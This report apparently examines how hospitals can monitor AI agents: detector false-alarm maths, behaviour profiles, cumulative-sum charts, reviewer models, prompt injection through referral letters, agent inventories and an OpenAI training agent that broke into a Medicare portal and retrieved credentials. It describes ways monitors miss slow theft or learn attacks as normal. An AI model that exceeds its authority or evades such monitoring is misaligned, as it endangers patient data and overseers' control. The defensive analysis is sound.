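Attacks are rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a hospital group's agents read 10,000 documents a day and one is hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alerts a day and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

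pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of documents that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.9%. The table shows what happens at other false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 570 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

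Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would barely help, because at a 1% false-alarm rate, still only 1% of alerts would be real. A smaller workload wouldn't change that share either. If the referral agent handled 100 letters a day, it would produce only one false alert a day, which a clerk could easily check. But the clerk would still see about 110 false alerts for every real one, and might have stopped looking closely by the time a real one appeared.

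A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. Kearns's detector rejected none of the legitimate requests behind the 400 reports in the redesign's accuracy test, but by the Wilson formula given earlier, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%. The hospital would have to test about 38,000 harmless documents without a false alarm to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.01%.

Monitors can reduce false alerts by requiring two different signs of an attack. If two checks each flag 1% of harmless documents and 90% of attacks, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag 0.01% of harmless documents and 81% of attacks. If 1 in 10,000 documents is an attack, about 45% of alerts will then be real. Two text filters would probably not achieve this, since the same odd letter could mislead both. It is better to combine signs from different systems, such as a suspicious letter followed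 by a lookup of the wrong patient's chart.

### Comparison with a normal profile

A profile of an agent's normal behaviour can reveal an attack that nobody anticipated, or an agent overstepping without an attacker. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built such a profile for a simulated clinic triage agent, which reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments. TraceAegis learns from records of normal runs the usual order of tool calls and the conditions under which each sequence occurs, then checks new runs against both. If the agent calls a department's tool before analysing the symptoms, the order is wrong. If it sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, the order may be normal, but the department doesn't fit the symptoms.

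TraceAegis uses a language model to summarise the conditions, and its accuracy depends on which model it uses. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 96% of abnormal runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it caught 93%, but only 72% of its alerts were correct.

These results look much worse at realistic attack rates. The published figures imply that about half the test runs were abnormal and the false-alarm rate was about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, the DeepSeek version would raise more than 300 false alerts for each real one. Other profiles have done worse. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier of agent activity that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

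A profile can also learn an attack as normal behaviour. TraceAegis adds new relationships between tools as it processes more records, but never removes old ones. If those records included an attack, the same sequence of calls would look normal from then on.

#### Detecting a slow change

An attacker may change an agent's behaviour too little for any single hour to look unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. Suppose a busy agent normally opens 40 records an hour. The hospital chooses an allowance of 2.5 records for ordinary variation and an alarm threshold of 25. If the agent opens xₜ records in hour t, the running total is:

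Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 40 − 2.5), starting from S₀ = 0

The total never falls below zero, so quiet hours can't build up credit that would hide a later rise. If the rate increases to 50 records an hour, each hour adds 7.5 to the total:

| Hour after the change | Records opened | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.5 | No |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | No |
| 3 | 50 | 22.5 | No |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | Yes |

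A simple limit of 60 records an hour would never have triggered an alarm. But real counts fluctuate, and if they varied randomly around 40, as calls to a switchboard do, these settings would produce a false alarm about once a week. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the alarm for a real attack.

The allowance also makes slow theft harder to detect. Someone who copied two extra records an hour would stay within it on average, and the only sign would be more frequent false alarms. Healthcare organisations take an average of 220 days to identify a breach, and in that time the thief could copy more than 10,000 records. If the hospital kept updating the usual rate from recent data, that rate would come to include the theft. Matching charts to letters, as suggested earlier, would find these lookups without waiting for a total to build up.

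### Review by a second model

A second model can judge an action that no rule covers. The most detailed measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. Its fast first stage, which answers only yes or no, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

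The reviewer sees the user's requests and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a document therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission.

People may do worse than automatic reviewers, at least when they have to approve many routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product. The testers also weren't working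 on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than a clinician would with a real patient. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a clerk who approves hundreds of bookings will notice the hostile one.

This design is harder to use for the referral agent, because the letter that states its task can also contain hostile text. A coding agent's task comes from its user, separately from any hostile text. The hospital could give the reviewer the referral agent's fixed job description, the patient number that ordinary software matched to the letter, and the agent's tool calls. The lookup of patient B's results would then stand out. But the reviewer can't judge whether four months is too long to wait without reading the letter, which would expose it to the same text as the agent.

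Reviewing models also have trouble with clinical content. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI judges, models that grade another system's output. Across eight designs, judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system, judges that gave pass-or-fail grades passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so adding a third or fourth model may not help much.

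A high overall score can hide such failures. If five notes in 100 are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but misses all five unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the cases a judge did not flag, because a judge cannot refer problems it does not detect.

### Attack or accidental drift?

All four methods can show that something is wrong without showing that anyone intended it. A run of late cardiology bookings could come from a poisoned referral rule, a model update or an honest mistake by someone editing the rules.

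*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) tested in simulation whether monitoring could separate deliberate attacks from accidental drift in primary care. It extends the simulated practice in *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), where AI tools handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals for 1,000 synthetic patients. In some versions, the referral tool's output feeds back into scheduling. The newer study added eight attack scenarios, ran each 100 times, and also tested an attack that poisoned triage data.

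The scenarios draw on six classes of attack from *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), which concerns the classification systems, such as diagnosis codes, that turn a visit into structured data:

- ontology poisoning, which corrupts the classifications themselves
- cascade injection, which plants an error that spreads from one tool to the next
- semantic confusion, which exploits ambiguity between categories
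- documentation flooding, which overloads the record
- knowledge supply chain compromise, which corrupts an outside source of medical knowledge
- feedback loop exploitation, which uses a system's own output to distort its later input

The most harmful attack scenario was also the least conspicuous, a distortion of only 1% repeated over 100 feedback cycles. It produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 for accidental drift, and was the only scenario to cross the study's threshold for clinically relevant amplification, meaning that errors grew well beyond their simple sum. A single 10% distortion without feedback produced an error of 0.39, which the study considers indistinguishable from noise in practice. Attacking documentation and coding together caused 1.55 times as much error as attacking one tool. Poisoned triage data led the system to rate 11.7% of patients as less urgent than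 they were.

The results suggest that a monitor should look for small, persistent changes as well as sudden large ones, as a cumulative-sum chart does. They are weaker evidence that a monitor could identify an attacker, because they measure the size of errors, not how often a monitor labelled their cause correctly. Also, only the 1% attack ran through a feedback loop, so the loop may explain much of the difference between it and the 10% attack. In the earlier simulation, errors with no attacker behind them also crossed the amplification threshold once the feedback loop was present, so a large amplified error is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack.

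Both studies simulate a single design with synthetic patients, and *Adversarial Ontology* describes its six classes as anticipated rather than drawn from real attacks. A follow-up, *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), examined real data from 275 hospital admissions and found a false-positive rate of 25.8%. No scoring method could remove these false positives because they came from the data themselves, so an alarm based on such data would often go off when there was no attack.

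The hospital could narrow down the cause by keeping a fixed set of test letters and running them again when the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent handles them differently than before, something in the agent, its model or its reference material has changed, and the change log may show whether someone announced an update. If it handles them as before, the incoming letters have probably changed.

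For systems that learn from user ratings, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests checking whether positive feedback and rule violations rise together. A joint rise may mean that an attacker is rewarding unsafe answers so that the system learns to give more of them.

### Why a changed diagnosis passes every access rule

Kearns's results showed that an attacker can change a diagnosis without extra access. Access rules specify which agent may use which tool on which record, so an agent allowed to fill in the diagnosis field can enter either "Covid-19 negative" or "Covid-19 positive". The agent's sequence of tool calls during the attack also matches the normal profile.

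An independent clinical check compares a medical AI system's conclusion with evidence that the attacker did not control. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes one that runs after the system has made a decision. It first separates observations in the record, such as symptoms and measurements, from interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any interpretation supports the decision, the check tests them all against the observations and medical knowledge. It removes those that fail, and the system decides again. A planted note that dictates a Covid-19 probability is an interpretation, so the check should discard it if the observations contradict it. A false observation, such as an invented temperature, would be harder to catch.

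Structured data can help monitors tell an attack from ordinary work. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, compares its written reports with facts taken from the EHR. In a demonstration, its developers altered a report to claim that a patient's fasting glucose was rising, when the record showed it was stable. The software flagged the conflict and showed the physician both versions. The demonstration used only one planted error, so it does not measure how often the method works.

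Many conflicts are harder to spot than a wrong number. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) points out that notes often describe a patient's condition or how several events are related, while tables hold only the underlying measurements. Its system, EHR-Inspector, breaks a note into events and searches the tables for evidence on each one. This check requires medical reasoning, so it can also make mistakes.

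For the referral agent, the check would compare the letter with the patient's chart. Suppose the altered letter describes a routine check-up, but the chart shows a recent heart tracing and a new prescription for angina. The agent could then pass the letter to a clinician instead of booking a visit in four months. But if the patient is new to the hospital, the chart is empty and the letter is the only evidence.

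In that case, someone has to check with the sender. A clerk could telephone the referring practice about five randomly chosen letters out of each day's 100, using the number in the hospital's own directory, not the one on the letterhead. If only one letter had been altered, the clerk would have just a 5% chance of picking it. If someone broke into the service that converts faxes to text and altered three letters a day, the clerk would have about a two-thirds chance of picking at least one within a week.

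## How does an organisation keep track of all its agents?

The hospital can monitor its referral agent because the IT department knows that the agent exists, which account it uses and where its logs are. If a clinic manager connected a second agent to the referral inbox without telling anyone, nobody would stress-test it or review its tool calls. The second agent would be unapproved, meaning that the organisation was using it without a formal review. Unapproved agents and AI tools are often called shadow AI.

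### What an agent inventory records

An inventory is a list with one entry for each agent. The referral agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the referral office, and a deputy | Someone answers for the agent, even if the manager leaves |
| Purpose | Book visits from incoming letters | Reviewers can recognise work outside that purpose |
| Data | Letters, all patient charts, contact details | Shows whom a breach could affect |
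| Tools | Chart lookup, rules search, calendar, messaging | Basis for the tool policy |
| Credentials | Account name, location of the access key, expiry date | IT can replace a stolen key quickly |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tool descriptions, permission list | Shows what has changed since the last stress test |
| Connections | Outside service that converts faxes to text | Shows which suppliers could pass on an attack |
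| Off switch | Disable the EHR account; on-call IT staff may do this at any hour | Someone can stop the agent at night |
| Next review | January 2027 | The hospital retires agents that nobody needs |

The entry records where the key is stored, but never the key itself. Even so, the hospital should restrict access to the inventory, because it would show an attacker which agents can read the most data.

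The hospital also has to decide which programs to list. A workable rule would be to include any program in which a language model can open patient data or change something in another system. This rule covers agent features that a supplier adds to a product the hospital already uses, which are easy to miss because nobody buys or installs anything new.

An inventory soon goes out of date if people only update it by hand. Software could compare it daily with the active accounts in the EHR. An account that behaves like a program but has no entry may belong to an unapproved agent. An entry whose account shows no activity may describe a retired agent, or one that is using someone else's login.

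### Why each agent needs its own identity

An agent that uses a doctor's login can do everything the doctor can do, and the hospital can't shut it off without locking the doctor out. With its own account, the agent can have narrower permissions and be shut off separately. Agents need the same identity, access and monitoring controls as any other user, according to Health Sector Coordinating Council guidance summarised by Imprivata (2026), a company that sells access management to hospitals. This is a sensible minimum, but a correct login only shows which agent is acting, not whether it is following malicious instructions in a letter it has read.

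How long a credential lasts also matters. A permanent access key works for a thief until someone notices the theft. HIT Consultant describes how Imprivata's product avoids this by giving agents short-lived tokens in place of stored keys. For the referral agent, such a system could work as follows:

1. The agent asks a separate program, the broker, for access to a chart.
2. The broker checks the agent's identity and the task number.
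3. The broker issues a token that allows one tool to read one patient's chart for five minutes.
4. The EHR checks the token before it returns anything.

If the EHR could enforce a token's limit to patient A, it would refuse the lookup of patient B's results in the attack described earlier. A short expiry time alone would not help, since that attack took less than a minute. The broker would also have to get the patient's identity from ordinary matching software, not from the agent. Imprivata's descriptions of its product are a seller's claims, not test results.

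### How common are unapproved agents?

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from companies that sell products to address the problem. Imprivata, for example, hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Of these, 72% said their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally" (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*).

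That 72% is a share of organisations, not of agents. A hospital that approved 99 agents and missed one would count towards it, and so would a hospital where someone used an unapproved chatbot. The true share could be higher, because leaders can't report agents they don't know about. A more specific result is that 37% described their way of setting up agents' identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved.

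TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that the share was about 73% among organisations with a chief AI officer. Appointing one may not help much, but organisations that have one probably also use more AI, which could hide any benefit.

Only 17% of the leaders thought existing methods of managing identity and access were sufficient without adaptation, but TechTarget reports that another 48% thought their approach was mostly sufficient and needed some changes. About two-thirds were therefore fairly satisfied with what they had. Another 20% wanted dedicated agent identities within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity with its own controls. Imprivata sells a product for managing agents' identities, so it benefits if hospitals find the 17% figure alarming.

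The survey also found agents in production at 28% of organisations, compared with 3% in the January survey that Microsoft co-produced. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the two surveys had different respondents and may have counted different things as agents.

In November, DNSFilter, which sells software that blocks connections to unwanted websites, reported that healthcare firms rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully, according to *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026). Providers recognised the risk of employees misusing AI but weren't doing enough to make sure the tools worked properly. DNSFilter also studied companies in general, and *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes security budgets growing while unapproved tools expose gaps in oversight. The findings of both studies favour the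 kind of product DNSFilter sells.

Other surveys point in the same direction, although they mostly concern tools, not agents:

- Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports that 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT's knowledge. A tool that AI helped to build need not be an agent.
- Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical AI, found that 40% of surveyed healthcare professionals and administrators had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work. Nearly 20% had used one.
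- Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey across industries by a seller of identity software, found that 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's view of its AI tools. But 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts.

Okta's comparison is the most useful of these because it covers employees as well as executives. It suggests that surveying only leaders, as Imprivata did, may miss much of the problem. None of the surveys counted actual agents, so nobody knows how many unapproved ones a typical hospital has.

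### What unapproved tools have already done

Patient data can leave a hospital without any agent being involved, as it did when a Johns Hopkins worker uploaded patient data to a public AI service. Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients in October 2026 that the worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool, according to Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. Colon (2026), in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, identifies them as patients of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore.

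*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) describes the file as a spreadsheet with names, record numbers, treatment dates, departments and medications, but no Social Security numbers. An internal review found the upload. The hospital told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete the data. The spreadsheet covered treatment from May to September and the case was public by 25 October, so the hospital must have found the upload within about eight weeks, much faster than the 220-day healthcare average.

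An organisation can approve a project without approving every tool that people use in it. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that a file with limited patient information was accidentally uploaded to an outside AI platform in May, during a study that its research ethics board had approved.

An older Canadian case involved something closer to an unapproved agent. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It joined through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. The note-taker transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary and transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

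An inventory of approved agents would not have listed this note-taker, because it belonged to a former employee. The hospital could have stopped it by removing the doctor from the invitation or by having the host admit each participant. Time limits also help. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes an Imprivata executive who wants an agent's credentials to work only for one task and a specified time. Meeting invitations could likewise expire unless someone renewed them.

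### How to find the agents that are missing

No single record shows every agent. The table gives some places to look, and its entries are judgements, not results of tests.

| Where to look | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections to AI companies' addresses | Personal phones, and agents inside approved products |
| Sign-in records | Outside apps that staff have allowed into their work accounts | Personal accounts |
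| EHR accounts and audit log | Programs with their own access, or a clerk's login that works at machine speed | Agents that use only email or files |
| Scans of work computers | Installed agent software and exposed access keys | Agents that run in a supplier's cloud |
| Purchase and expense records | Paid subscriptions | Free tools, and features that come with an update |
| Questions to suppliers | Agent features in existing products | Anything staff set up themselves |
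| Questions to staff | Tools that no technical record shows | Tools that people prefer to hide |

Network logs could have shown that someone at Johns Hopkins was using a public AI service, but not necessarily that the upload was a patient list. Blocking all such services would prevent some uploads and move others to personal phones. Staff are more likely to admit to using an unapproved agent if the hospital offers to review it before deciding whether to ban it.

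The hospital can also estimate how many agents it has not found, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose network logs reveal n₁ = 30 unapproved agents and questions to staff reveal n₂ = 20, with m = 12 on both lists. The hospital now knows of 38. If each method finds agents independently of the other, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

About 12 agents would still be missing. The real number is probably higher, because the two methods are not fully independent. Someone who hides an agent from a survey may also run it on a personal phone, where neither method would find it.

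### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

The most detailed account of a healthcare company securing its own agents comes from Maiti, vice-president of trust at the healthcare technology company Commure and head of another company, nFactor Technologies. Maiti describes nine OpenClaw agents that run Claude, each on its own virtual machine. They need outside services including GitHub and Slack, so many of them probably do software development and office work rather than patient care.

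Maiti groups the threats into six domains and proposes four layers of defence. The first is gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system so that a hijacked agent can't reach other programs on the machine. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, which is negligible when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

The second layer is a credential proxy, a separate program that holds the access keys. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still misuse the proxy, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The third layer blocks and logs connections to any address outside an agent's approved list. Someone has to keep that list current, because online services change their network addresses.

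The fourth layer is meant to make the model distrust hostile text. Each message comes with sender details that the sender can't edit, and labels mark quoted text and tool results as untrusted. The agent's instructions also contain five rules, including one against treating quoted text as a command.

The design was far from complete in March 2026, when Maiti wrote about it:

| Threat domain | Planned defence | In place by 11 March |
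|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Credential proxy | Credential files with tighter permissions |
| Misuse of the agent's ability to run commands | Sandbox | Separate user accounts |
| Data sent to outside addresses | Approved list for each agent | Filtering of website names, and traffic logs |
| Hostile instructions and false identities | Sender details, labels and written rules | Written rules |
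| Excessive database access | No dedicated layer | No specific control reported |
| Differences in configuration between agents | Audit agent | First scan of the whole fleet |

The gap in database access matters most for a hospital. Maiti warns that an agent could return unrestricted patient data unless there are limits on the rows and columns it can query, but none of the four layers sets them. The full design would also do little against the attack on patient B's results, because that attack needs only permitted tools.

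#### What the audit agent found

The company's AI audit agent, Tony, scans the other agents for exposed credentials, unsafe file permissions, differences between machines and missing prompt rules.

Its first scan of the fleet, on 11 March, found four high-severity faults on three machines. Three of the faults were the start-up file with 12 access keys and the two readable credential files mentioned earlier. The fourth was a key for Amazon's AI service in another agent's start-up file. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, and a second check confirmed the repairs. Four medium-severity findings, all involving credentials in working files, remained unresolved.

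The same-day repair may not have ended the exposure. The procedure removed keys from the start-up files and saved backups of those files, but Maiti does not mention replacing the keys. If the old keys still worked, anyone who had copied them before the scan could still use them, and so could anyone able to read a backup that contained them.

The other six machines had no findings above low severity at the first scan. Maiti credits this to the 90-day hardening programme, but there is no earlier scan to show whether the machines had improved.

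#### Do the claims hold up?

The stated 90 days do not fit the paper's dates. The unprotected starting version dates from 3 February, improved versions followed on 16 February and 9 March, and the audit took place on 11 March, 36 days after the starting version. Ninety days from 3 February would end on 4 May, but the paper is dated March. The agents may have been running before February, but the paper gives no measurements from that time.

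Maiti calls the full four-layer architecture the "current migration target", but often describes the layers as if they were already protecting the fleet. The results therefore come mostly from simpler measures, such as firewalls and file permissions. All nine agents had the written rules, but these belong to the layer Maiti considers the most brittle, because it relies on the model to obey. OpenClaw also lets agents edit their own instruction files, so a hijacked agent might be able to delete the rules.

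The claim about known attacks is also too strong. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, but in the body claims direct protection against nine, partial protection against one, and none against another, which is outside the design's scope. The paper's table supports only eight direct matches and one partial match, because one of the eleven cases was helpful cooperation between agents and needed no defence.

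More importantly, these matches are theoretical, and Maiti reports no attempt to repeat the attacks on the protected agents. Maiti says that labelling untrusted text made agents less likely to follow injected instructions in testing, but gives no figures. The design may well be good, since most of its layers don't depend on the model's judgement. To measure its benefit, the company would have to run the same attacks on the old and new versions, as Kearns did with the medical report application.

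### The risk of a powerful audit agent

The audit agent can log in to all nine machines and change files on them. Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. An attacker might not need to contact it directly. A hijacked agent could write hostile instructions into one of its own working files, which the audit agent would read during a scan. A successful injection could spread from one machine to all nine.

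The company limits the audit agent's account to fleet management and relies on the protected cloud log described earlier. That log records administrative changes to cloud resources but not commands run inside a machine, so it would miss much of what the agent does after logging in unless each machine also sends its own records to a protected store. The agent is also allowed to configure audit logs, so the company needs to stop it from reducing what they record in future.

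Maiti suggests three alternatives for future work: ordinary automated scanners, separate systems for finding and fixing faults, and audit records protected by dedicated security hardware. Ordinary scanners look like the best place to start. All four high-severity faults involved either keys in a file or the wrong file permissions. A simple script can check for both, and it would not follow instructions hidden in the files it scans.

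Splitting permissions between programs and people would reduce the damage from a mistake or an attack. At the hospital, a scanner could be allowed to read settings but not change them. A second program could make a few fixed repairs, such as tightening a file's permissions, and a person could approve anything else. A language model could explain the findings if the hospital gave it the scanner's report but no login to the machines. The report should leave out the contents of the scanned files, since they could include text written by an attacker.

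If the hospital still chose to use an audit agent with broad access, that agent would need its own inventory entry, with an owner and an off switch that the agent can't control. The hospital should also stress-test it before any other agent.

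## What happens when an agent has gone wrong?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. No health body had deployed the agent, but the case matters to hospitals because official findings and released emails show in unusual detail how two organisations noticed, investigated and reported what the agent had done.

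### The Medicare incident

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's description, quoted by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

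Looking for the spending figure, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The agent then turned to the Medicare portal. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read source code and internal files and wrote files to the server, still looking for the figure.

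Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Like the referral agent that opens five charts to find a match, it went further than it should have with no attacker involved.

OpenAI did not discover this at the time. It began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company then delayed telling the Australian government because it wanted to give a full account.

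At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article from a website that tracks AI incidents. Services Australia's security team saw the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September and began checking it on Monday. On Tuesday, it confirmed the weakness and informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security agency. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

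### What the agent reached

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information or of a wider breach of the agency's network, although investigations were continuing. This is plausible because the portal exists to publish statistics.

But OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had accessed credentials. In its email of 10 September, it said it had found no evidence of this. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the statement that accompanied OpenAI's apology, acknowledged that the model had retrieved some credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggests that this may explain the government's alarm. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use. OpenAI made this error after spending about a month establishing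 the facts, so its assurance about patient records would be more credible if investigators could confirm it from the server's logs.

OpenAI also described what its agents did at three other government sites, two of which belong to health bodies:

| Site | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to query a reporting system | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
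| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics, and tried to bypass access controls without success | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime-mapping tool | Application configuration, operational logs and website metadata |

OpenAI says its agents accessed no individual medical, survey or crime records at these sites. It is unclear how much of the Victorian material the department meant to be accessible. OpenAI later found that its agents had also accessed non-public historical data on bushfires in June. The site involved was the sixth Australian government site it had notified, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

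### Who could have noticed sooner?

The evidence about the portal's own monitoring is indirect. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. This suggests that either the portal raised no alarm or nobody acted on one. It does not show whether the agent's commands were missing from the logs or were recorded but never reviewed.

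OpenAI was better placed to notice because it knew the agent's task and could see each step. The failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare came before the break-in and could have served as a warning, as refused tool calls can in a hospital. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a person for urgent review. But the company was judging a case it already understood, so its claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one.

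Services Australia could not see the task or switch the agent off. But it could have watched for a web server that reads its own source code or creates new files in response to a request for statistics. Such behaviour is suspicious whether a person or an AI agent causes it.

A hospital operates the referral agent, and its patient portal and online referral forms are open to agents that other organisations operate. It is therefore responsible for monitoring both its own agents' actions and what outside visitors make its servers do. It also needs a security contact who reads urgent messages even at weekends.

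An incident plan should not depend on first deciding whether an event is an attack. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government's processes worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to identify novel incidents like the OpenAI Medicare incident. Uncertainty about its novelty delayed wider discussion across government. The review also found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in timing and method. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It had already told departments to check the security of outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports.

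### Measuring the delays

Organisations can measure a response with three intervals:

- Time to detect runs from the start of the event until the organisation recognises it.
- Time to contain runs from detection until the harm can no longer continue.
- Time to notify runs from detection until the organisation tells those affected.

OpenAI and Services Australia detected the incident on different dates, so each needs its own calculation. All dates here are Australian:

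| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's time to detect | Break-in, 19 June | Internal record, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI's time to notify the agency | Internal record, by 12 August | Email, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's time to detect | Break-in, 19 June | Staff see the email, 11 September | 84 days |
| Government's time to notify the public | Staff see the email, 11 September | Announcement, 24 September | 13 days |

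OpenAI's email came just under 83 days after the break-in. Bot Mutiny also gives 84 days for this delay, but that count runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

These dates don't establish how long containment took. Services Australia was already repairing the portal on 14 September, but the repairs may have continued after that date. Full containment would also include replacing the credentials that the agent retrieved.

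Services Australia's 84 days compare well with the healthcare average of 220 days to identify a breach, but only because OpenAI told the agency. Staff took a day and a half to read OpenAI's email. The longest delay within the agency's control was the next 11 days, before staff first contacted OpenAI for details. They needed four of those days to confirm the weakness. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

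OpenAI was much quicker to report the access to the bushfire data. It discovered the access on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. Detection was still slow, because the access had happened about three months earlier.

Days are too coarse a unit for the referral agent, because in the attack described earlier only 12 seconds passed between the lookup of patient B's results and the message that disclosed them. Paging a person, as OpenAI's new monitoring does, would start the response sooner but wouldn't stop that message.

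### Other incidents in health organisations

The Medicare incident is unusually well documented, but it involved an outside agent. Public evidence about failures of hospitals' own agents is thinner. At Johns Hopkins and Loma Linda, patient data was uploaded to AI services, and neither case shows an agent exceeding its authority. The Ontario note-taker acted more independently, but that was in 2024. Maiti found weaknesses in nine live agents, with no reported attack.

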